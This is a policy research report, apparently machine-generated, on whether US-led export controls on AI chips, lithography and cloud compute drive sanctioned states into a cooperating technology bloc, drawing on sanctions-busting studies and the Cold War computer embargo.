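# Whether exclusion from AI supply chains pushes sanctioned states into a technology bloc

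## What are states excluded from, and what would make them a technology bloc?

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips that few firms can design and even fewer can manufacture. The United States and its allies control most of the steps in making them, and since October 2022 the US government has used that position to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. It does so mainly through export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods or technology to listed countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea face restrictions on chips and many other things, and some of these restrictions are much older. Exclusion means using export controls or sanctions to deny a state AI chips, chipmaking tools, software or cloud computing. The excluding coalition is the United States and the states that apply its controls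 or join its supply-chain agreements.

A technology bloc is a group of states that trade, produce and set standards together and hold a common position under outside pressure. Shutting several states out of the same market gives them a reason to trade with one another, pool their engineers and write their own rules. But exclusion may not turn them into a bloc, because they are short of the goods they would need to share, they don't always trust each other, and China sells far more to Western customers than it is likely to sell to Iran or Belarus.

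### From chip design to cloud access

The supply chain starts with the design of AI accelerators, the chips built to train or run AI models. Most of the firms that design them are American: Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts one firm's share of the accelerator market at about 86 percent. Designers depend on software to lay out billions of transistors. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the main suppliers of this software, and Akimitsu reports that the top three firms hold 74 percent of the market. China's best-known designer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators.

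The next technology is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers. For this reason, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) takes the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese EUV. China is further along with the older technique, deep ultraviolet (DUV). *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese production of an advanced DUV machine had begun by July 2026. But according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), China makes five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate,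 China has hardly any machines to spare for a partner.

Chips are fabricated in factories called fabs, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the production of advanced ones. Akimitsu repeats an estimate that Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips. The source of that estimate dates from 2021, so the exact number deserves little weight, but nobody disputes that Taiwan makes most of these chips. TSMC also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one working unit.

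High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly, is a separate bottleneck. Three firms supply essentially all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker produced HBM in volume as of November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. The shortage has raised prices. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card in September 2026, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). A Russian or Iranian buyer would be bidding against Chinese firms for that card.

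An AI chip is of little use without a software stack, the programming tools that tie AI models to a make of chip. Engineers have spent years writing code for Nvidia's stack, CUDA, and moving to another make of chip means rewriting or at least retesting much of that code. Huawei's stated goal is for its Ascend chips to run every AI model (The Irish Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). If it succeeds, foreign buyers of Ascend will build on Huawei's tools and find it hard to switch, much as Nvidia's customers do now.

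Operators then install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, and many rent them out over the internet as cloud computing. A user in one country can train a model on chips in another without importing anything. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The finished models are the last link in the supply chain, and access to them also depends on a government's permission. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't separate foreign users from domestic ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone until the start of July.

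Akimitsu compares these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, chip design software 2,030, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. A buyer that loses one cloud provider can look for another, but a fab that ASML is barred from supplying has no other seller of EUV machines. Akimitsu regards this loss of supply, more than a higher price, as the threat from a bottleneck.

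Other countries also depend on China. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. More generally, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that American designers depend on Asian fabs and memory, while the fabs depend on foreign equipment. China is therefore a target of exclusion that can also exclude others, which sets it apart from a state like Belarus.

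### The legal instruments

The basic tool is the licence requirement. Exporters need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send goods on its control list to certain destinations. The list controls accelerators according to their total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become a common unit for counting AI hardware, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The most tightly controlled category of data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800.

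Exports that require a licence can still be approved. Officials can apply a presumption of denial or judge each application on its merits, and they can switch between the two without changing the list, as they did for China in January 2026 with Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips.

The Entity List names particular foreign firms, institutes and agencies that need a licence even for goods that other buyers in their country can get without one. Huawei has been on it since May 2019.

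The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. It can reach a chip designed in Shenzhen and made in Taiwan because practically every advanced fab uses them. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its latest revision, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

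Sanctions, which the US Treasury mostly administers, restrict money and dealings more than goods. They freeze assets and forbid Americans to do business with a person, a bank or a whole country. Secondary sanctions penalize firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned state. A Chinese bank that handles a payment for a Russian electronics importer may break no Chinese law, but since December 2023 it has risked losing its access to the dollar. Of these instruments, secondary sanctions bear most directly on cooperation between excluded states, because they penalize the firms and banks that take part in it.

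For years the system had a large gap, because BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud did not count as an export. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia, for example, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), which includes all five excluded states. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of a frontier laboratory. Operators can't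 avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites, and those already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule's text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), lists import restrictions and a lower export-control status among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

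### How far each state is excluded

| State | Main measures and dates | Exclusion from AI hardware, in law | Effect of the rule of 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Huawei on the Entity List, May 2019; controls on accelerators and chipmaking tools, October 2022, wider from November 2023; controls on HBM, December 2024 | Partial: no EUV machines, a presumption of denial for the best accelerators, case-by-case review for some weaker ones, most ordinary chips freely available | Licence requirement for large-scale rental of US chips abroad |
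| Russia | US and allied controls on chips and other electronics, February 2022; secondary sanctions on foreign banks, December 2023 | Near total | Same requirement, on top of a near-total ban on hardware |
| Belarus | Most of the Russian export controls, March 2022 | Near total | Same as for Russia |
| Iran | US trade embargo, 1995; secondary sanctions from 1996, with partial relief in 2016 and a return in 2018 | Near total | Extends to foreign-owned data centres; the embargo already bound American firms |
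| North Korea | US embargo, 1950; UN sanctions, 2006; UN ban on sales of machinery and electrical equipment, December 2017 | Total | Same as for Iran |

Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement for advanced chips has also applied to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in these countries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still does (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

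Four of the five states in the table have lost legal access to nearly all Western chips. China has lost access only to a narrow range of the most advanced chips, and still buys and sells everything below them. It has the most to offer the other four, but also the most to lose if it is seen offering it. North Korea also differs from the others, because the UN ban on it binds every member state. China and Russia both voted for that ban, so a Chinese firm that sold servers to Pyongyang would be breaking a rule its own government helped to make.

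The Chinese row may soon change again. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual US defence bill. The last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One measure would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the bill.

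### What would count as a bloc

The hypothesis is that exclusion causes these states to cooperate more on AI than they otherwise would have over the same years. We can observe how much they cooperate, but not how much they would have cooperated without exclusion. Extensive cooperation doesn't establish the hypothesis, because China and Russia had growing trade and a shared dislike of American power well before October 2022 and might have cooperated anyway. Even a small amount of cooperation could be consistent with the hypothesis if there would have been almost none without exclusion.

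Measuring C₁ comes first, and four tests help with that.

1. Trade in the restricted goods. Do these states sell one another the accelerators, chipmaking tools, memory or computing power that the coalition denies them? Oil and drones don't count. Neither does downloading a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone in Texas can do as well. Transshipment, the moving of goods to a restricted buyer through a third country, is a harder case, since a smuggler in Hong Kong with a crate of Nvidia chips may be serving nobody's foreign policy.
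2. Joint production. Do they design or make things together, with each side putting in something the other lacks? A memorandum of understanding is weak evidence. A shared production line would be strong evidence.
3. Shared standards and institutions. Have they adopted common technical standards, or joined bodies whose rules change what members do? The coalition has Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain grouping of 2025, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, but founding a body is the easy part.
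4. A common position under pressure. When one member faces a threat, or receives an attractive offer to break ranks, do the others bear some cost to keep the group together? Voting the same way at the United Nations costs very little.

The fourth test is the most demanding and probably the most informative, because states can pass the first three for purely commercial reasons. The tests also do not establish whether exclusion is the cause. A bloc could form mostly for other reasons, and exclusion could increase cooperation considerably without producing a bloc.

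States that share only a supplier are not a technology bloc. Suppose China sells Ascend servers to Russia, Iran and Belarus, and nothing else happens. Trade in restricted goods would be high, and all three buyers might well adopt Huawei's software, but China would be the hub, the member on which the others depend for supply. China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea make ten possible pairs. A bloc would differ from a set of customers in the six pairs that don't include China, such as Russia and Iran or Belarus and North Korea. If almost nothing connected with AI passes between the states in those pairs, the five are not a bloc.

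It also matters whether the hub acts as a supplier or an ally. A supplier sells when the price is right and stops when the risk gets too high, while an ally sometimes sells at a loss or goes short itself. When HBM is as scarce as it was in late 2026, every accelerator that Huawei exports is one that a Chinese laboratory can't have, so exports on favourable terms would be a real sign of commitment, whereas exports at the full market price would show only a commercial motive. Dependence also gives the hub power over its customers, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued about trade in 1945, and customers who foresee this may prefer to keep a Western option open.

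### What a halt regime is, and why the answer matters to it

A halt regime is an international agreement to stop AI development beyond a set level, with verification and penalties. No such agreement exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. In a halt regime, the "coalition" is the group of states that have signed, led in this draft by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory onwards, and require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored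 site. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then economic sanctions and, as a last resort, other measures to disrupt their AI work.

The penalty for staying out of a halt is thus largely the exclusion that China, Russia and the rest already live under. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a similar design, in which members would by default deny any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reviews proposals by Haydn Belfield, who has called the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. Both the tracking and the penalty work because so few firms make the essential parts, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking new chips would become substantially harder if production spread to more places. If exclusion pushes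 its targets to build a second supply chain together, each use of it weakens the threat. Much then depends on whether China joins the agreement, as Scher and colleagues assume. If it does, Russia or Iran would face the penalty with no hub to supply them. Otherwise China would face the penalty too, and it is the one excluded state that already makes accelerators in quantity and could sell them to the others.

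## Why might exclusion drive states together, and have past sanctions done so?

A state excluded from a supply chain still wants the goods it can no longer buy. Russian firms still wanted servers after February 2022, and Chinese laboratories still wanted accelerators after October 2022. This unmet demand is the simplest reason to expect excluded states to turn to one another, provided that one of them makes something the other can use.

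The coalition also loses some leverage over a state each time it cuts that state off. A firm with large sales in the West has good reason to turn away an Iranian customer, because it could lose those sales. Once they are gone, the firm has less to lose by accepting one.

Sharing fixed costs is another reason to cooperate. Writing a software stack costs about the same however many engineers use it, so partners who share one each pay less. But the partner with fewer users saves more per user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stack costs 100 to write and that China has 95 users and Russia 5. Alone, China pays 1.05 per user and Russia pays 20. Together, each pays 1 per user. Russia saves 95 percent and has a strong reason to join, while China saves 5 percent and may decide that this isn't worth the trouble of working with a foreign partner.

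Shortages also raise prices inside the excluded state, so traders who can get goods across the border earn more than usual and have a reason to keep the route open. Shared resentment of the sanctions can give governments some common ground, but it doesn't provide any money.

Secondary sanctions are one of several forces that work against cooperation, and Europe's experience with Iran gives some idea of their strength. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany built Instex, a payment channel meant to protect trade with Iran, and the European Union told its companies not to comply with the American measures. Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, noted that seven more European states had said they would join Instex, but still expected very little from it. Instex completed a single transaction before its owners closed it in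 2023. Although these rich states had agreed on a policy, their firms preferred to keep their access to the American market.

Scarcity makes excluded states compete for the same few goods. A state that stops relying on one supplier may also fear becoming dependent on the next. Some of these states are old rivals, such as China and Russia, which fought over their border in 1969 when Russia was part of the Soviet Union.

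### When would a Chinese supplier sell to Russia?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese supplier would earn 5 from selling a batch of chips to Russia. If it sells, it has a 10 percent chance of losing its access to Western markets and suppliers, which is worth 100 to it. The expected loss is 10, so the supplier refuses.

Now suppose the coalition has already excluded the supplier from most of that business, and the rest is worth 30. The expected loss falls to 3, so the supplier sells.

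But exclusion can also make chips scarce, because a supplier without the best machines or memory produces fewer of them. If each batch sent to Russia costs the supplier 4 in lost sales at home, the deal costs it 7 in total, and it refuses again.

Put generally, the supplier sells when

g > pV + s

where g is the gain from the sale, p the probability of punishment, V the value of the Western access it still has, and s the home sales it gives up. With these numbers and no scarcity, V has to fall below 50 before the sale pays. With scarcity, it has to fall below 10. The United States can also stop the sale by raising p: when V is 30 and chips are plentiful, any risk above one in six is enough. The Chinese government can push the other way in the scarce case by paying the supplier a subsidy of more than 2.

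Firms differ widely in how much they still have to lose. Huawei has already lost much of its access to American technology, but a large Chinese bank that clears dollar payments could lose a great deal, and the sale needs both. If the bank earns 0.1 for handling the payment and its dollar business is worth 100, even a 1 percent risk of losing that business means an expected loss of 1, ten times the fee. The bank may therefore refuse the payment even when Huawei is willing to sell.

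The example also leaves out time. If the buyer's engineers learn the supplier's software, a first sale may bring years of further orders, and the gain is then more than 5. Scarcity can also pass. If Chinese factories add capacity while Western markets stay closed, s shrinks and V doesn't recover, so a refusal in one year may become a sale a few years later.

### Dependence and chokepoints

Even with a willing seller, a buyer may hesitate to depend on that seller. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman explained that trade gives a state influence because the state can threaten to stop it. The threat is strongest when the partner gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it. The same flow of goods can make up most of a small country's trade but very little of a large one's. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade,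 while Bulgaria accounted for one or two percent of Germany's. Both governments knew that Germany could stop the trade with little harm to itself.

Exclusion worsens this imbalance because each Western supplier that leaves Russia makes the Chinese ones harder to replace. China's leverage therefore grows even if China does nothing. Hirschman's argument thus gives a reason to expect sanctioned states to buy from China, but no particular reason to expect Iran and Belarus to trade with each other.

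Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Banking messages, internet traffic and many supply chains pass through a few central points, because each new user gains most by joining the network everyone else already uses. A government with legal authority over such a point can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

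Iran experienced the chokepoint effect in the spring of 2012, when the European Union barred it from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that most banks use for international payment messages. *Busted Sanctions* (Early, 2015) describes what happened next. Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for lira, kept the lira in Turkish banks and used it to buy gold. Couriers then flew the gold to Dubai, mostly in hand luggage, since each visitor could legally bring in 50 kilograms. Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rose from $7 million in July 2012 to $1.9 billion in August. The scheme worked until new US sanctions on the precious-metals trade with Iran curbed Turkey's part in it. A GPU cluster is harder to transport by hand than gold, and it needs spare parts and software updates after delivery.

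States that fear a chokepoint have a motive to build a way around it, but an established network is hard to leave because so many others use it. The first bank to leave SWIFT has few other banks to exchange messages with, and the first laboratory to leave CUDA finds less code it can reuse. Leaving is easier as a group, which is a good reason to form a technology bloc. But the new network would also have a centre. If that centre were Huawei's software stack, the Chinese government would have a version of the power over Russia and Iran that the United States has now.

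### Can pressure split rivals?

The United States could try to keep its adversaries from combining, which scholars call a wedge strategy. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that states can do this through selective accommodation, conceding something to a lesser adversary so that it stays away from the main one. His two cases are Britain's attempt to win over Italy in the late 1930s and Germany's attempt to win over the Soviet Union in 1939. Germany got its pact that August, but Britain failed, and Italy entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940. Germany succeeded partly because it was willing to hand over eastern Poland, while Britain had nothing as attractive that it was ready to give.

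Crawford calls this capacity reward power. CNA (2022), an American defence research organisation, summarised a discussion in which he set out questions a government should ask before trying a wedge. They include how much it matters which way the target moves, whether the government can offer the target more of what it most wants than its adversary can, and whether its own allies will go along.

The other method is pressure, which Crawford thinks works less well because it strengthens the ties between the states it is supposed to separate. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa finds this logical but says there are enough historical counterexamples to cast doubt on it. He argues that governments usually prefer rewards and turn to pressure when they see the target's alignment as a grave threat. Yin's dissertation *Accommodation or Coercion* explains the choice between rewards and pressure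 by the government's leverage over the target and how closely the target already cooperates with the adversary on security.

Pressure can divide partners by making one of them ask for more than the other will give. Some American officials hoped the embargo on China in the 1950s would do this. At the CNA discussion, the analyst Andrew Taffer argued that the United States eventually divided China from the Soviet Union through pressure first and accommodation later. This order makes sense because pressure shows the target how little its partner will do for it, and a later offer gives it an alternative to that partner.

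These arguments fit the supplier example quite well. Pressure pushes the supplier towards Russia if it lowers V, the Western business at stake, and away from Russia if it raises s, the home sales forgone. A reward raises V. If the United States let the supplier's Western business recover from 30 to 60, the expected loss from selling to Russia would be 6, and the supplier would refuse to sell even if it had plenty of chips. The case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's H200 for China works in this direction, whatever the motive, because it gives China something it could lose. A ban on Blackwell sales would remove a possible reward but also make chips scarcer, so it could raise or lower Chinese exports to Russia.

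A reward for Russia is harder to design. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Crawford favoured concessions to Russia, including on Ukraine and Georgia, and in 2022 he still saw compelling reasons to separate Russia from China. Taffer doubted that this was possible in the near term, since American voters and allies were unlikely to accept a settlement in Ukraine on terms Russia wanted. His colleague Dmitry Gorenburg suggested rewarding China to work against Russia instead.

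### Who helps a sanctioned state?

Sanctions busting is trade or aid from third countries that undercuts sanctions. Early tested how it affected 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, and distinguished two kinds of sanctions buster. Trade-based busters sharply increase their trade with the target for profit. Aid-based busters give money or goods for political reasons and at their own expense, so they are much rarer.

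Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) estimates that when one country busts American sanctions through trade, they become 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year and the United States becomes 7 percent more likely to give up. It also estimates that a rise of about $230 million in foreign aid to the target makes success 9 percent less likely and failure 41 percent more likely. But aid can make a target vulnerable, because sanctions succeed more often when that aid suddenly falls.

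These numbers measure whether sanctions achieved their aims, not whether they drove the targets together. Who helped the targets matters more for that question. Early found that trade-based sanctions busters tend to have large, open economies, to lie near the target and to have traded with it before. Allies of the United States are far more likely than other countries to become sanctions busters. Britain, Canada and Japan fit the profile, and the UAE was an American military ally when it became Iran's main conduit. In most of this history, sanctioned states got help from countries friendly to the United States, which had the goods and felt safe enough to sell them.

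The closest case to a political bloc in Early's book is Cuba, which the Soviet Union and China supported during the Cold War and Venezuela supported later. Early concludes that a government will fund this kind of help only if it has a strong political motive, money to spare and no workable way to provide the help through profitable trade. China was an exception to the last condition after the Cold War, since it gave Cuba aid as well as trading with it. If the theory holds for AI, we should expect China to sell accelerators to Russia where it can and rarely give them away.

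Early also found that a target's allies are more likely than other states to help it, but Golub disputes this. Allies normally trade more with each other than other states do, so high trade under sanctions may only reflect the existing relationship. Golub therefore tested whether a defence pact raises trade more when American sanctions are in force than when they are not. The data cover trade between targets and third countries from 1950 to 2006, with nearly 390,000 yearly observations of country pairs. The model compares each pair with itself over time and controls for factors including economic size and population.

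Golub found no sign that allies helped sanctioned states by trading more with them. Between 1950 and 1991, a defence pact raised trade between the target and its ally by roughly 37 percent in normal times but by only 15 percent under American sanctions. Between 1992 and 2006, a pact normally raised the ally's exports to the target by about 24 percent, but this increase almost disappeared under sanctions. When Golub controls for trade agreements and shared currencies, the estimated Cold War drop shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that pacts did not increase trade further under sanctions than that they harmed the targets.

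America's allies behaved differently after the Cold War. For a third country that did 1 percent of its trade with the target, a pact with the United States raised exports to the target by about 17 percent when the target was not under sanctions and 49 percent when it was. Golub and Early agree on this point, at least for the later period.

Sanctioned states mostly can't get AI chips from firms in countries allied with the US, because the foreign direct product rule already covers many of the substitutes those firms could sell. A state that once bought substitutes from an American ally now has to turn to China or smugglers. That might make cooperation between excluded states more likely than Golub's results suggest. China and Russia also have no mutual defence pact, so his test applies to them only by analogy.

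Both datasets are also old. Eric Lorber, in a reply published by Cato Unbound, writes that American practice changed in 2005, when the United States began to rely on other countries' unwillingness to lose access to its financial system and technology. Early's cases end before that change, and Golub's data cover only its first year or so. The record may also omit some of the cases where help from other suppliers would have been greatest, because a government that expects such help may never impose the sanctions.

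### Where Iran's exports went

Unlike aggregate trade figures, customs records can show whether sanctioned firms found new customers or different firms took their place. *Sanctions and export deflection* (Haidar, 2017) uses 1.81 million of these records, covering every non-oil export shipment from Iran between January 2006 and June 2011. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia restricted these exports in March 2008, while most other countries did not. Haidar could therefore track where each firm's goods went before and after that date.

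The exporters that had sold to the sanctioning countries lost about $410 million a month there and gained about $270 million a month elsewhere, so they redirected two-thirds of the lost trade. Large exporters recovered 86 percent of what they had lost, while small ones recovered only 16 percent. When firms redirected a product, they cut its price by about 8 percent and sold roughly 12 percent more of it. Maia Güell, who discussed the paper when it appeared, inferred that the markets they turned to had been open to Iranian firms all along, but the firms had preferred to sell elsewhere.

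Politics affected where Iranian exporters redirected their sales. More of them went to countries that voted with Iran in the UN General Assembly. Among exporters that had never sold to the sanctioning countries, sales grew about 11 percent a year faster in countries that a senior Iranian had visited to discuss trade. Existing business mattered even more. Firms that already sold the same product in a country increased their exports there by 65 percent after the sanctions.

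China overtook the European Union as Iran's top trading partner in this period, but China was growing very fast for reasons unrelated to Iran. The economist Shang-Jin Wei argued that the paper might therefore overstate the effect of sanctions. Haidar replied that the result doesn't depend on one country. He also checked whether the financial crisis could explain the pattern. Iranian sales to both China and the United States fell in the crisis, but only those to China recovered, which fits sanctions better than a general slump.

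Haidar's study is the best evidence here that exclusion itself redirects trade towards friendlier states. However, it concerns goods that Iran could already make. A copper exporter can find many other buyers, while an importer of accelerators has hardly any other makers to turn to. Haidar also found that standard goods such as copper moved more easily than differentiated ones such as carpets, which take more effort to market. An accelerator with its own software stack is extremely differentiated. Haidar's two-thirds is therefore a poor guide to how much of its lost chip supply Iran or Russia could replace, and is probably far too high.

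### Trade between blocs since 2022

*Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test on the present blocs. The researchers sorted countries by how they voted at the UN as of 2021. The quarter closest to the United States formed one bloc, the quarter closest to China another, and the rest counted as nonaligned. They then fitted a gravity model, which explains trade between two countries by features such as their size and the distance between them, to quarterly data from the start of 2017 to the start of 2024. The model gives each pair of countries its own baseline and allows for anything that affects all of one country's trade at once, such as a recession. With these controls, they estimated how trade between the blocs changed, relative to trade within them, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

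That change is a relative fall of about 11 percent, converted from a logarithmic coefficient of −0.1212. The standard error implies a range from about 1 to 21 percent. Announced foreign investment projects between the blocs fell by 12 percent relative to those within them. By the same method, trade between East and West during the Cold War was 67 percent lower relative to trade within the two camps.

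After Russia invaded Ukraine, trade between blocs weakened relative to trade within them, mainly because the blocs moved apart and not because their members grew closer. According to the IMF's *Cold War II* (2023), a speech by Gita Gopinath, trade growth within blocs slowed from 2.2 percent before the war to 1.7 percent, while trade between blocs went from growing 3 percent to shrinking about 1.9 percent. Russia is a clear exception, since China's share of its trade more than doubled after the invasion.

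The result is less certain for the countries most relevant to this report. Gopinath and colleagues also tested a narrower eastern bloc of Belarus, China, Eritrea, Mali, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria against a western bloc of the United States, Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The estimate is almost the same size, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. This eastern bloc also does not include Iran or North Korea.

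The effect may grow over time. In the Cold War, trade between the blocs took at least five years to fall significantly behind trade within them, and more than a decade to reach its lowest point. The recent data cover barely two years after the invasion.

Nonaligned countries, however, may slow the formation of a bloc. During the Cold War, trade with them also fell behind trade inside the blocs, by about 37 percent. Since 2022 it has kept pace, and countries such as Mexico and Vietnam have gained a larger share of American imports while buying more from China. This matters for the supplier example because a Chinese firm that reaches American customers through Vietnam still has Western business to lose. An excluded state with a helpful nonaligned neighbour also has less need of other excluded states.

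All of these figures describe total trade, which includes far more oil, cars and machinery than chips, so they would barely change if Russia doubled its purchases of Chinese accelerators. The model also cannot separate the effects of the October 2022 chip controls from those of the war, the sanctions on Russian banks or Europe's decision to stop buying most Russian oil, because all of these fall in the same period.

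### Do sanctions change alliances and votes?

Haidar's study and the one by Gopinath and colleagues use UN votes to explain or sort trade, so neither can show whether sanctions change a country's political allegiance. In Haidar's study, political sympathy helps determine where Iranian goods go, but the trade data can't show whether the extra trade then produces more sympathy or more votes. Early's and Golub's tests also take alliances as given.

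Case studies offer more direct evidence. CNA examined six attempts by China or Russia to draw American allies away from the United States between 2013 and 2021. Only Russia's arms sales to Turkey clearly succeeded, setting Turkey against the rest of NATO. Rewards generally worked better than pressure, which sometimes drove the target closer to the United States. The clearest example is Australia, which responded to Chinese pressure by strengthening its American alliance.

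Six cases is a small sample, and in all of them the target had a rich and powerful protector that wanted to keep it as an ally. Australia could lose Chinese customers and still count on American weapons and a defence treaty, but Iran has no such protector.

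## What happened when the West embargoed computers in the Cold War?

The West restricted Eastern European countries' access to computers for more than forty years while they were allied with the Soviet Union. They could not turn to the United States, as Australia could when China put pressure on it. During that time they built a family of computers with the Soviet Union, which makes them the closest precedent for a technology bloc of excluded states. China faced a stricter embargo in the 1950s while it was also a Soviet ally, but that alliance broke up.

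### What CoCom withheld

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and eventually Australia used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods to keep from communist countries. CoCom had 17 members by the end, and no treaty bound them. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States controlled re-exports, meaning what a foreign buyer did with the goods afterwards.

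The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), divides CoCom's early history at 1954. Before then, the United States persuaded its allies to wage economic warfare, which aimed to weaken the whole Soviet economy. Afterward, the allies would accept only a strategic embargo on goods with a fairly direct military use. Export controls still covered computers, and later also covered integrated circuits (chips) and the machines for making them.

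The controls on computers depended mostly on performance, so a slow machine might get a licence where a fast one would not. This gave CoCom's members something to bargain over. *Computers and the Cold War* (Cain) describes how Washington kept Britain in CoCom by letting it sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling the faster ones. Some licences came with conditions. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) explains that the seller could limit the machine's capacity, demand regular reports on its use, or station its own staff on site.

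The United States also controlled more goods than CoCom did. In 1968 its list included 1,300 categories that CoCom's did not, and Eastern Europe could easily buy goods in 1,100 of them from America's allies. Even IBM, the American firm that dominated the industry, had sold computers to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1967. The computer embargo was therefore partial, much like China's exclusion from AI chips today, and it was tighter for the Soviet Union than for its Eastern European allies.

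### Choosing a machine to copy

In the mid-1960s, Soviet factories made many kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs. Users also modified their machines, so even two computers of the same model might not be compatible. IBM had just solved this problem for its own customers with the System/360, a range of small and large computers announced in 1964 that all ran the same programs. A customer could buy a bigger one without rewriting its programs.

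The Soviet government decided to build a similar range, called ES EVM ("Unified System of Electronic Computers") or Ryad ("row"). The project was already under way in February 1967, when a ministry directive put a design bureau in charge of it, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. A government resolution expanded the project that December. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined by formal agreement in December 1969.

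It is less clear when the Soviet Union settled on IBM's design. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked the decision about five years before the agreement. But Polish government records in Sikora (2019), *Polska Droga do RIAD*, show Soviet officials still discussing alternatives with their allies in early 1969. Sikora suspects that the officials may have decided long before and pretended to be undecided because they knew Poland would object.

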